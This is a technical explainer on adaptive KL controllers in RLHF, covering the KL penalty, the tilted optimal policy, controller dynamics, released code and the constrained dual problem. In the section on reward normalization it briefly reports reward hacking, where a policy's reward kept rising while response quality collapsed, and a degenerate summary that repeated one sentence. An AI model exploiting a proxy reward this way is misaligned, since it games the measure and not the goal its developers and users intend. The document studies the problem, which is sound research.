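# Adaptive KL controllers that hold a language model at a fixed divergence from its reference model

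## The KL penalty, its coefficient and the tilted policy it aims at

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes a language model that already writes fluent text and trains it to earn higher scores from a second model, which imitates human judgments of its responses. The scoring model only approximates those judgments, so developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the trained model drifts from the model it started as. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. An adaptive KL controller changes the weight of the penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target set in advance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used such a controller in some experiments and a constant weight in the rest. Most later pipelines that keep the penalty use a constant weight.

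### Reference model and reward model

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the policy, π, is the copy that training changes. Given a prompt, such as an article to summarize, each model assigns a probability to every possible response. At the start of training, both models assign the same probabilities.

The reward model, r, takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that labellers struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so they showed four responses to the same prompt and asked which was best. They then fitted r to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, where the probability of choosing a response is exp(r) for that response divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. With two responses this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer a to b is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a)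 − r(b)))). A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability of preferring the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 to 88%.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if the only goal were to maximize r, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if r captured human preferences perfectly. In practice r is also wrong in places. It was trained, at least initially, on samples from the reference model, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from such samples. Ziegler and colleagues give both reasons for the penalty and add a third for their style tasks, where the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

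### KL divergence and nats

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is an average over the policy's own samples:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. A response that is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model contributes a log ratio of one nat to the average.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. A sample of A contributes ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, and a sample of B contributes ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The KL divergence is the average over the policy's samples, 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats. A policy that always answered A would have a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for this reference model.

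The divergence depends on its direction. Averaging over the reference model's samples and inverting the ratio gives 0.51 nats for the same pair. In *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert stresses that the RLHF penalty uses the policy's samples, so it penalizes the policy for putting probability where the reference model would not. For real text, practitioners generate responses with the policy, add up the tokens' log-probabilities under each model and take the difference.

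The penalized objective is then

maximize E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where β is the penalty coefficient. In Ziegler and colleagues' implementation each sampled response earns r − β·log(π/π_ref), which has the same average. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as the price of movement away from the reference. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), speaks of how to spend a "KL budget".

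The coefficient β is in units of reward per nat, so a value of β can be interpreted only if the scale of r is known. Multiplying both β and every score by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Some authors also use β for the inverse quantity. For instance, a β of 10 in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) is what Ziegler and colleagues would write as 0.1.

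### The tilted policy

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and the proof takes a few lines. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) sets it out in much this form. Fix a prompt and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_π_ref[ exp(r/β) ]

Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Put this in place of r in the objective, and the π_ref terms cancel:

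E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The term β·log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the unique optimum, and any other policy π scores exactly β·KL(π‖π*) lower on the objective. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the same identity on the condition that Z is finite.

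This optimum is the tilted policy. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. If A scores 1 higher than B in the example above, tilting multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(1/β). At β = 5 the factor is 1.22, and the policy moves only to 55% against 45%. At β = 0.455 the factor is 9, which gives the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and B's probability is close to zero.

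Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the tilted policy, since it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, says that the penalized optimum reweights responses that the base model already supports and cannot add new ones. This is a weak restriction in practice, because the output layer of a standard language model gives every string of tokens some positive probability. The supported responses therefore include texts too unlikely to appear in a billion samples. Whether the tuned model produces them depends on how far the tilt can raise their probability.

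Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Training with the penalty is then approximate inference. Their derivation requires rewards that are never positive, so that exp(r) can be a probability. A reward with a known maximum can be shifted to meet this condition, but no shift works if the reward has no maximum.

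Training does not reach π* exactly, because a network with finitely many parameters may be unable to represent it and because runs stop early. The penalized objective still pulls the policy toward π*, and most provable results about the penalty concern π*.

### The range bound

The amplification of a response is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. For the tilted policy this is exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest rewards that any response to the prompt can receive. The numerator is at most exp(r_max/β). Z is an average of exp(r/β), so it cannot be smaller than the smallest value in the average, exp(r_min/β). Therefore

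π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp( (r_max − r_min)/β )

The difference r_max − r_min is the reward range. The reverse argument shows that no response's probability shrinks by more than this factor. Because the limit holds for every response, it also holds for the total probability of any class of responses, such as those that contain an insult. Kang states the two-sided version for rewards between −B and B, where the range is 2B.

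With a reward range of 2 and β = 0.5, the tilted policy can make a response at most e^4, or about 55, times as likely as it is under the reference model. A response that the reference model produces once in a million samples will turn up at most 55 times in a million.

How close the tilted policy comes to the bound depends on how rare the high-scoring response is. Suppose one response scores +1 and everything else scores −1, with β still at 0.5. If the reference model already gives the good response half the time, its amplification is only 1.96, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the reference model gives it 1% of the time, the amplification is about 36, and at 0.1% it is about 52. The bound is therefore close to exact for rare behaviours that the reward model scores highly, which is where people most want a bound.

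The bound also loosens very quickly as β falls. Lambert cites a constant β of 0.05 in open-instruct, an open-source training codebase. With a reward range of 2, that would allow a factor of e^40, or roughly 2 × 10^17, which is too large to be a useful guarantee even though the reward is bounded.

### Scores without a natural range

Most reward models have no firm limits on their scores. A typical one is a language model with its output layer replaced. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives the usual formula, which multiplies a learned weight vector W by h, the network's internal representation of the last token. Nothing restricts the resulting score to an interval. Mroueh calls such rewards "unbounded by construction" and therefore rejects the assumption of a bounded reward as unrealistic. Any one trained network does have a highest score for responses of a given length, since there are only finitely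 many of them, but nobody knows what it is, and it may be far above any score seen in training.

Comparison data do not determine the absolute level of the reward scores. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the gap between two scores, so, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, adding a constant to all scores leaves it unchanged. The constant does not affect the tilted policy or the range of scores, but it means that a score of 8 is neither high nor low in itself. Because labellers compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the spread of scores over a whole dataset is not the range for any one prompt.

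The scale of the scores is the bigger difficulty. When labellers disagree, the data determine the gap between two responses' scores. For example, if 73% of labellers prefer one response, the best-fitting gap is 1. When labellers always agree, a wider gap always fits better, though the improvement shrinks as the gap grows. The final gap then depends on how long the developers train the model and how strongly they regularize it.

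*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) evaluated more than 80 reward models on a benchmark and found that the magnitude and distribution of scores vary from model to model. Few of the distributions were Gaussian, and fewer were centred on zero. *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models* (2025) describes a scoring model for satellite-image data. Its developers used the raw scores as a reward without knowing their possible range, and training became very unstable. Squashing the scores with a sigmoid did not help, probably because they fell where the curve is flat, above 10 or below −10.

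The common remedy is to normalize the reward. Ziegler and colleagues shift and rescale r so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over responses sampled from the reference model. This gives β a stable meaning, since each nat of KL divergence now lowers the objective by β standard deviations of the reference model's own scores. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source implementations built on PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual training algorithm) similarly normalize the scores of newly sampled responses before subtracting the KL term. Dividing these scores by their current standard deviation s while β stays fixed moves the optimum exactly as multiplying β by s would, so the effective coefficient changes with s even though β is nominally constant.

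Normalization fixes the spread of the scores but not their extremes. Suppose one reference response in a million gets a high score and all the others get the same low one. With mean 0 and variance 1, the high score must be about 1,000 and the low one about −0.001. At β = 0.5 the range bound is e^2000, and the tilted policy gives the one-in-a-million response practically all the probability. A developer who estimated the mean and variance from ten thousand samples would miss that response 99 times in 100, and its score could then be even higher.

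Some experimental evidence suggests that standardizing is not enough. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a model of about two billion parameters with PPO under several treatments of the reward. When they standardized scores by a running mean and deviation, the reward kept rising while the quality of the responses collapsed. A judge model preferred these responses to the starting model's 0.03% of the time, after a correction for length. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of the running mean failed as badly, perhaps because those limits move as the policy's scores rise. Their own method passes the difference between the policy's score and a reference response's score through a sigmoid, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1, and the resulting model's responses were preferred 71% of the time. These results come from one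 model and one dataset, and Fu and colleagues argue for bounded rewards because of the stability of training, not because of amplification.

A sigmoid limits the reward's range to at most 1, so the range bound applies again. The bound is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and e^100 at β = 0.01, another coefficient that Fu and colleagues tried in their runs with unshaped rewards.

The analysis so far takes β as given. An adaptive controller instead raises β when the measured divergence is above a target D and lowers it when the divergence is below D. The exponent of the range bound then depends on a coefficient that the user didn't choose, as well as on an unknown reward range. What can replace the range bound when D is fixed instead of β?

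## How the controller adjusts the coefficient

A fixed β sets the penalty per nat of divergence, but not the total divergence a training run reaches. Ziegler and colleagues found that models with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. A policy further from the reference model generally earns a higher reward and writes less natural text, so one run may outscore another because its method is better or only because it diverged more. The reason they give for the controller is that bringing every run to the same divergence rules out the second explanation.

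### The rule and its settings

After each batch of responses, the training code estimates the policy's KL divergence from the reference model and then changes β:

e = clip( (KL − D)/D, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β·(1 + K·e), with K = 0.1

The error e is the measured KL minus the target, divided by the target. The clip function limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 6 nats and a measured KL of 6.6, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 9 nats the raw error is 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the same as it would at 60 nats. The size of the correction therefore depends on the error only between 4.8 and 7.2 nats. Outside that range, β falls by 2% per update if the KL is too low and rises by 2% if it is too high.

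Ziegler and colleagues used the controller for their style tasks, in which a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continued a book excerpt by 24 tokens. The target was 6 nats when labellers rewarded vivid description and 10 nats when they rewarded positive, happy text. For a third set of runs, with a smaller model and a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers, the target was 8 nats. The researchers used those runs to compare training directly on the classifier's score with training on reward models fitted to a limited number of its labels, with five seeds each. Such a comparison is not very informative unless the runs have similar divergences.

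The 2019 summarization experiments used a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.03 for Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset). A coefficient of 0.03 penalizes a large drift only lightly. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce the 2019 results, and the ICLR Blogposts version includes some summaries from a Reddit run. One of them mostly repeats the sentence "We're dating now." It scored 2.09 and its log ratio against the reference model was 19.45, but the penalty reduced the score by only 0.59.

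### The released code

OpenAI released code for these experiments, and its controller has no constant called K. It multiplies β by

1 + e·n_steps/horizon

Hugging Face gives the settings for both style tasks as an initial β of 0.15, a target of 6 nats and a horizon of 10,000, although the paper's target for sentiment was 10 nats. If n_steps is the number of responses in a batch, the paper's batch size of 1,024 divided by the horizon is about 0.10, which matches K = 0.1.

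However, OpenAI's released configuration for the descriptiveness task had a smaller batch of 512, which halves K to about 0.05. In *Preference learning for ABC music generation*, gwern (2019) adapted the code to write Irish folk tunes, and the patch shows the original lines next to their replacements. gwern used a batch of 18, a target of 25 nats and an initial β of 0.02, and kept the same horizon. The table gives the controller's resulting speed, calculated for a horizon of 10,000.

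| Setting | n_steps | Effective K | Largest rise in β per update | Updates needed to double β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | 1,024 | 0.10 | 2.0% | 34 |
| OpenAI's released configuration | 512 | 0.05 | 1.0% | 68 |
| gwern | 18 | 0.0018 | 0.036% | about 1,900 |
| A caller that passes 1 per update | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.002% | about 35,000 |

In the first three rows, doubling β takes about 35,000 sampled responses regardless of batch size. The horizon therefore sets how fast the controller adjusts β per response, and K varies with the batch size.

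The last row describes an easy mistake to make. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* contains the same formula, but its documentation describes n_steps as the number of training steps taken. If a developer took this literally and passed 1 after each update, with a horizon of 10,000, the controller would barely adjust β. It could change β by no more than 4% over the length of Ziegler and colleagues' style runs, which used two million responses, or about 1,950 updates of 1,024 responses each.

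Another port, PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.utils*, cites the 2019 paper and measures KL from the initial policy, but it averages the log ratio over tokens instead of summing it over the response. Its n_steps is the number of KL values recorded since the last adjustment, one for each batch of generated text. Copying a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000 into this version would make the target far looser and the controller far slower.

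Hugging Face's post also wrongly describes the measured quantity as the KL divergence "between the current policy and the previous policy". The paper's formula measures KL from the reference model. In the post's own figures, the approximate KL between the policies before and after the first two epochs of training with OpenAI's original optimizer was about 0.0004. A controller that compared successive policies would measure similar values at every update, far below a target of 6, so it would lower β for the whole run.

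### Early training and overshoot

At K = 0.1, each update can raise or lower β by at most 2%. At that maximum rate, doubling or halving β takes about 35 updates.

The first measured KL is zero, so the raw error is −1. The clip limits it to −0.2, and β falls by 2% per update until KL reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 100 updates, β falls from 0.15 to 0.15 × 0.98^100, or about 0.02. Without the clip, β would fall by up to 10% per update.

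KL is low during this period because the policy has not had time to move, not because 0.15 was too high. By the time KL nears the target, the controller has cut the coefficient to a small fraction of its earlier value, and the optimal policy is much further from the reference model. If scores are normalized to a standard deviation of 1 and one response scores one standard deviation above another, the optimal policy at β = 0.15 raises the first response's odds against the second by a factor of e^6.7, or about 800. At β = 0.02 the factor is e^50. A few dozen updates will not take the policy that far, but they move it in that direction, and KL passes the target.

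β starts to rise only once KL is above the target, and a return from 0.02 to 0.15 takes at least another 102 updates. KL does not stop growing as soon as β turns upward, either. It stops when β is high enough that the penalty balances the pull of the reward at the policy's current position.

How far KL overshoots depends on how quickly the policy responds to β, which varies with the learning rate, the optimizer and the model. In Hugging Face's reproduction, KL reached 17.5 nats, almost three times the target, in one sentiment run with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and PyTorch's version of the Adam optimizer. The post attributes such spikes to the optimizer, which takes larger steps early in training than the TensorFlow version that OpenAI used, so this run isn't clean evidence that the initial fall in β causes overshoot. It does show that the controller can do little about a fast rise in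 KL, since it raises β no faster at 17.5 nats than it would at 7.2.

Measurement errors can have a similar effect. Estimates of KL from samples can be negative, which Hugging Face mentions as a familiar problem in RLHF code. The controller responds to a negative estimate as it would to a policy far too close to the reference model, lowering β by the full 2%.

### A sum of past errors

Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller", presumably because each change in log β is proportional to the error. Control engineers would classify it differently. Taking logarithms of the update, and using the fact that log(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, gives

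log β_T ≈ log β_0 + K·(e_0 + e_1 + … + e_(T−1))

Log β is therefore K times the sum of all past errors, plus a constant. Engineers call this integral control. In proportional control, log β would depend only on the current error, so it would return to its starting value whenever KL was on target.

Integral control suits the goal of making runs comparable because the right β for a given target is unknown in advance. A purely proportional rule would need a permanent error in KL to keep β away from its starting value. An integral controller sums past errors, so β can settle at any value, but only where the clipped errors average zero. Because of the clipping, a brief spike to three times the target counts no more than a KL 20% above it, so a run's clipped errors can average zero even if its KL sometimes moves far from the target.

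The rule also assumes that the policy can reach the target. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, no policy can be more than 0.69 nats from the reference model. If the target were 1 nat, β would keep shrinking towards zero throughout training. The controller lowers β when KL is below D and raises it when KL is above D, so D is a level to maintain, not just an upper limit.

Integral control tends to oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) studied this problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, using simulated robots that had to reach goals without touching hazards. A standard way to train under a limit on some cost is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and, after each update, add to λ a multiple of the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. They point out that this rule is also integral control, and they saw overshoot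 or slowly settling oscillations in most of the environments they tried.

A rough calculation suggests that a KL controller is also prone to oscillation. Assume that a 1% cut in β eventually raises KL by 2%, which is about right for weak tilts, and that at each update KL closes a fraction 1/τ of the gap to its eventual level. After a small error, KL then oscillates around the target whenever τ is greater than 1/(8K), or 1.25 updates at K = 0.1. Almost any real training run responds more slowly than that. If τ is 50 updates, one full oscillation takes about 100 updates, and each swing is roughly two-thirds the size of the one before. A run of 1,950 updates is long enough for such swings to die out. However, OpenAI's code reduces the learning rate to zero over the run, so the policy responds more and more slowly to β, and a late disturbance may never be corrected.

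To reduce the oscillations, Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the multiplier λ. The first is proportional to the current excess cost, so λ jumps as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and drops back as soon as the excess disappears. The second, the derivative term, is proportional to the latest increase in cost, so it can raise λ before the cost reaches the limit. Together with the running sum, which is the integral term, they make a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a standard design in engineering. The proportional term damped most of the oscillations and kept rewards high over a wide range of settings, and the derivative term removed overshoot. Speeding up the integral term also reduced the oscillations, but at high speeds λ swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

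In the spring calculation, adding the current error to log β with a weight of 1 triples the damping, so each swing is about a fifth the size of the one before. Stooke and colleagues tested robots rather than language models, and unlike KL, the robots' costs do not start at zero by construction. The derivative term looks the most relevant to that difference, because it would raise β while KL was climbing towards the target, when Ziegler's rule lowers it.

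One advantage of Ziegler's rule over the controller of Stooke and colleagues is that K needs no adjustment when the rewards are rescaled, because the rule changes β by percentages. Stooke and colleagues note that if every reward is ten times as large, the right multiplier and all of their controller's settings must be ten times as large too. When they rescaled the rewards without adjusting the settings, training behaved very differently, and they had to add a correction based on the sizes of the gradients. Under Ziegler's rule, if a reward model's scores grew tenfold, β could make up the difference in 117 updates, changing at its maximum rate. The partly arbitrary scale of a reward model's scores therefore matters less with a fixed D than with a fixed β, once β has had time to adjust.

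### PPO's earlier penalty

Lambert traces the idea of an adaptive penalty to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, the algorithm Ziegler and colleagues used to train their policies. The paper proposed a penalty on each update's divergence from the policy just before it. Its rule doubles β for the next update if that divergence is more than 1.5 times its target, halves β if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and otherwise leaves β unchanged.

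This rule can move β from 0.15 to about 0.02 in three updates, while Ziegler's needs 100. Schulman and colleagues report that β's starting value hardly matters because β adjusts quickly. Large corrections are less risky here because the divergence is measured afresh for each update and depends mostly on the β used in that update, whereas the divergence from a frozen reference model results from every update so far.

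The PPO paper's main proposal was clipping the ratio of new to old action probabilities, the method PPO became known for. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping reached an average of 0.82. The adaptive penalty reached 0.74 at best, with a target of 0.01, and the best fixed penalty reached 0.72.

Limiting each step does not limit the total distance from the reference model. Suppose that every update finds the exact optimum of E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_old), where π_old is the policy before the update. The first update multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), apart from normalization. The second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again. After n updates the policy is proportional to

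π_ref·exp(n·r/β)

This is the tilted policy for a coefficient of β/n. A hundred updates at β = 1 give the same policy as a single penalty against the reference model at β = 0.01, and the exponent in the range bound is a hundred times as large as for one update. The formula doesn't describe Schulman and colleagues' method exactly, because their penalty averages over samples from the old policy instead of the new one, but small steps in the same direction accumulate there too.

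The policy's total divergence from the reference model can exceed the sum of the divergences from individual updates. If scores follow a bell curve under the reference model and each update tilts the policy by the same amount, the divergence after n updates is n² times that of a single update. At 0.01 nats per update, the policy is 6.25 nats from the reference model after 25 updates and 100 nats away after 100. Ziegler and colleagues relied on PPO's step limits to keep individual updates from wrecking the policy, but they needed a penalty measured from a fixed model to control the total divergence.

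## What a fixed divergence does to the tilted policy

With a constant β, the ideal policy maximizes E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). That objective does not describe a run with a controller, because β changes after every update. A constrained problem describes it better:

maximize E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ D

The controller solves this constrained problem only roughly, because it can overshoot and because it tries to hold KL at D rather than just keep it from exceeding D. Still, if a run settles with KL at D and β steady, its policy approaches the solution of the constrained problem. The reason is easiest to see for a single prompt, where D is the divergence allowed on that prompt, although real targets are averages over many prompts.

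### The solution is still a tilted policy

The identity behind the penalized optimum, rearranged, holds for any policy π and any positive β:

E_π[r] = β·log Z + β·KL(π‖π_ref) − β·KL(π‖π*)

Here π* is the tilted policy at that β, and Z is E_π_ref[exp(r/β)]. Suppose that at one particular β the tilted policy lies exactly D nats from the reference model. Call this coefficient β(D) and its policy π_D. Any policy that obeys the constraint has a KL of at most D, so

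E_π[r] ≤ β(D)·log Z + β(D)·D − β(D)·KL(π‖π_D)

For π_D, the last term is zero and the two sides are equal. Every other permitted policy earns less reward than π_D. The coefficient β(D) is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which a KL penalty has the same optimum as the KL limit.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues prove this result for language models in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), where the exponent α corresponds to 1/β here. Mroueh states the version in which D limits the average divergence over prompts. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), Balasundaram and Rameshwar write out the solution for text in which each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text and the reward is a sum of local terms.

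The inequality also limits how far a nearly optimal policy can be from π_D. Yang and colleagues also show that if a permitted policy's mean reward is within ε of the best, its KL divergence from π_D is at most ε/β(D). With β(D) = 0.29 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.35 nats. A policy with nearly the best reward for its divergence is therefore close to π_D, whatever algorithm produced it, though the guarantee weakens as β(D) gets smaller.

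### Only one coefficient fits

It remains to show that β(D) is unique. Write t for 1/β and ψ(t) for log E_π_ref[exp(t·r)]. The first derivative of ψ is the mean reward under the tilted policy, and the second derivative is the variance of the reward there. Since log(π*/π_ref) equals t·r − ψ(t), averaging over the tilted policy's samples gives

KL = t·ψ′(t) − ψ(t)

Differentiating, two terms cancel and leave

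dKL/dt = t·ψ″(t) = t·Var(r)

The variance is positive as long as the reference model can produce at least two responses with different rewards. So KL rises strictly with t and therefore falls strictly as β rises. KL is zero when β is infinite, and each KL value corresponds to at most one β.

β(D) is the rate at which the best attainable mean reward rises with the target divergence D. As t increases, mean reward grows at the rate Var(r) and KL grows at the rate t·Var(r), so mean reward grows by 1/t, or β, per nat of KL. If a controller has settled at β = 0.3, raising the target by 0.1 nats would raise the best attainable mean reward by about 0.03.

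With a fixed KL coefficient β, the optimal policy moves away from the reference model only while each further nat of divergence adds at least β to the expected reward. A controller that fixes the divergence at D instead moves the policy D nats, however little reward the last of them adds.

### The dual problem

The upper bound on E_π[r] holds at every positive β, not only at β(D). The lowest of these bounds equals the best attainable reward:

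max E_π[r] = min over β of { β·log E_π_ref[exp(r/β)] + β·D }

The left side optimizes over all distributions on strings, while the right side, called the dual problem, minimizes a convex function of one number.

Hu and Hong (2012) derived this formula for robust optimization in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*. In that setting, a planner has an estimated distribution for something uncertain, such as demand, but does not fully trust it. The planner looks for the decision with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution within η nats of the estimate. Finding that worst distribution is the same problem as finding the best policy, with cost in place of reward and η in place of D.

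The proof covers discrete and continuous distributions, bounded or not. It requires the reward to have a light right tail under the reference model, meaning that E_π_ref[exp(s·r)] is finite for some positive s. With a heavy tail, the best attainable reward is infinite, however small D is.

Hu and Hong also connect the formula to a standard bound on probabilities, which helps to interpret a divergence in nats. Let V be the minimum of the dual, which equals the optimal policy's average score. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a reference sample scores V or more is at most the average of exp((r − V)/β), and at β(D) this average is exactly e^(−D). For D = 6, at most 1 reference sample in 403 scores as high as the optimal policy's average.

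### Rescaling the reward

Replacing every reward r with a·r + b, where a is positive, does not change the optimal policy at a fixed divergence. Each policy's mean reward becomes a·E_π[r] + b, so the ranking of policies stays the same, and the divergence constraint does not depend on the reward.

The multiplier does change. At the coefficient a·β, the new tilt is

exp( (a·r + b)/(a·β) ) = exp( b/(a·β) )·exp( r/β )

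The first factor is the same for every response, so it cancels in the normalization and leaves the old tilt at β. The new multiplier is therefore a·β(D), and the policy is unchanged.

Once D is fixed, the partly arbitrary scale of a reward model's scores has no effect on the optimal policy. Developers still have to choose D, and a target that suits one model may not suit another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that KL-constrained training of Pythia 6.9B stayed stable while using only a small KL budget, and concludes that effective budgets depend on the model. Hu and Hong list the lack of practical guidelines for choosing η among the limitations of their approach.

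### Rewards that follow a bell curve

If the reference model's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, everything has a closed form. Log Z is μ/β + σ²/(2β²), so the dual function is

μ + σ²/(2β) + β·D

Setting its derivative to zero gives

β(D) = σ/√(2D), with a mean reward of μ + σ·√(2D)

Hu and Hong obtain the same expressions for normally distributed costs. Tilting changes the mean of the scores, but they are again normally distributed with standard deviation σ. At D = 6 and σ = 1, β(D) is about 0.29 and the mean rises by 3.46 standard deviations. The rise is proportional to the square root of D, so doubling the rise takes four times as many nats.

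With a fixed β, the divergence is σ²/(2β²). At β = 0.15 and σ = 1, that is 22 nats, and the mean score rises by 6.7 standard deviations, to a level that fewer than one reference sample in ten billion would reach. If σ doubles to 2, the divergence grows to 89 nats. A controller with a target of 6 nats would instead double β, which would leave the policy unchanged.

The controller's initial β for the 2019 style tasks was also 0.15. If σ were 1 on each prompt, the right coefficient for 6 nats would be nearly twice that, and the controller's cuts to β early in training would move it in the wrong direction. In practice σ is probably smaller, because Ziegler and colleagues normalized the scores to variance 1 over all prompts together, and some of that variance comes from differences between prompts. If σ were 0.52, the right coefficient would be 0.15.

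Mroueh proves that if the reference scores have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve, no policy can raise the mean reward by more than σ·√(2·KL), however it is trained. Here σ is a parameter that bounds the tails. For a reward with range R, the same argument limits the rise to R·√(KL/2). At a KL target of 6, that limit is 1.73 times the range, which is no help because the mean can never rise by more than the range.

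### The shape of the scores still matters

The invariance covers only reward changes of the form a·r + b. Applying a sigmoid to the scores keeps the responses in the same order but compresses the gaps between scores at both ends, which changes the optimal policy.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. Unlike the tilted policy, it uses only the ranking of the scores, so no increasing transformation of them affects it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar compare the two at the same divergence, for single-step responses whose scores never tie. They find that the distributions match exactly only when the scores have a maximum and the shortfall below it follows an exponential distribution. The matching n satisfies log n − (n − 1)/n = D, so a divergence of 6 nats gives an n of about 1,096.

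That shape also has an exact solution, as does its mirror image, in which scores start at a minimum and become exponentially rarer above it. The table compares both with the bell curve. All three distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and the values are calculated from the formulas above.

| Scores under the reference model | β(D) at D = 6 | Rise in mean score at D = 6 | KL at a fixed β of 0.15 |
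|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential shortfall below a maximum | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 1.2 nats |
| Bell curve | 0.29 | 3.46 | 22 nats |
| Exponential excess above a minimum | 1.12 | 8.22 | no optimum exists |

The β that produces a divergence of 6 nats differs by a factor of more than 1,000 between the top and bottom rows, even though the standardized scores have the same mean and variance in every row. Normalizing the reward and fixing β therefore doesn't hold D fixed.

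In the bottom row, Z is infinite for any β of 1 or less, so the penalized objective has no maximum at β = 0.15. Real models have finitely many responses of a given length, so their Z is finite, but the optimum would be at the far end of the tail. The constrained problem still has an ordinary solution, because an exponential tail is light enough to satisfy Hu and Hong's condition.

In the top row, the policy gets almost all of the possible reward gain at low divergence. At a fixed β of 0.15, it moves 1.2 nats from the reference model and gains 0.87 standard deviations. A target of 6 nats adds almost five nats of divergence but only 0.13 standard deviations of reward. Whether the extra divergence is worthwhile depends on how else it changes the text, which the reward does not measure.

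### Small differences in reward

Scale invariance is a drawback when the scale of the scores is informative. Suppose all the plausible responses to a prompt are about equally good, and their scores follow a bell curve with σ = 0.01. A fixed β of 0.15 gives a divergence of about 0.002 nats, so the policy hardly moves. A controller with a target of 6 nats lowers β to about 0.003. The policy's text then changes as much as it would for σ = 1, but the mean reward rises by only 0.035.

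Score differences this small may be noise. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that the learned score is a proxy estimated from a finite set of comparisons and then optimized as though it were the goal. If the labels for some kind of prompt were random, the fitted scores would still differ slightly between responses, and keeping D fixed would shift probability toward the responses that happened to score higher.

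Genuine disagreement among labellers raises a similar problem. If 55% of them prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap is 0.20, and if 88% do, it is 2. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5. At a fixed β of 1, the tilted policy reproduces the labellers' proportions, choosing A 55% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. At a fixed divergence of 0.3 nats, it chooses A 87% of the time in both. The controller would settle at β = 0.11 for the narrow majority and 1.07 for the wide one.

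So the invariance discards an arbitrary quantity when labellers always agree, but a meaningful one when they disagree.

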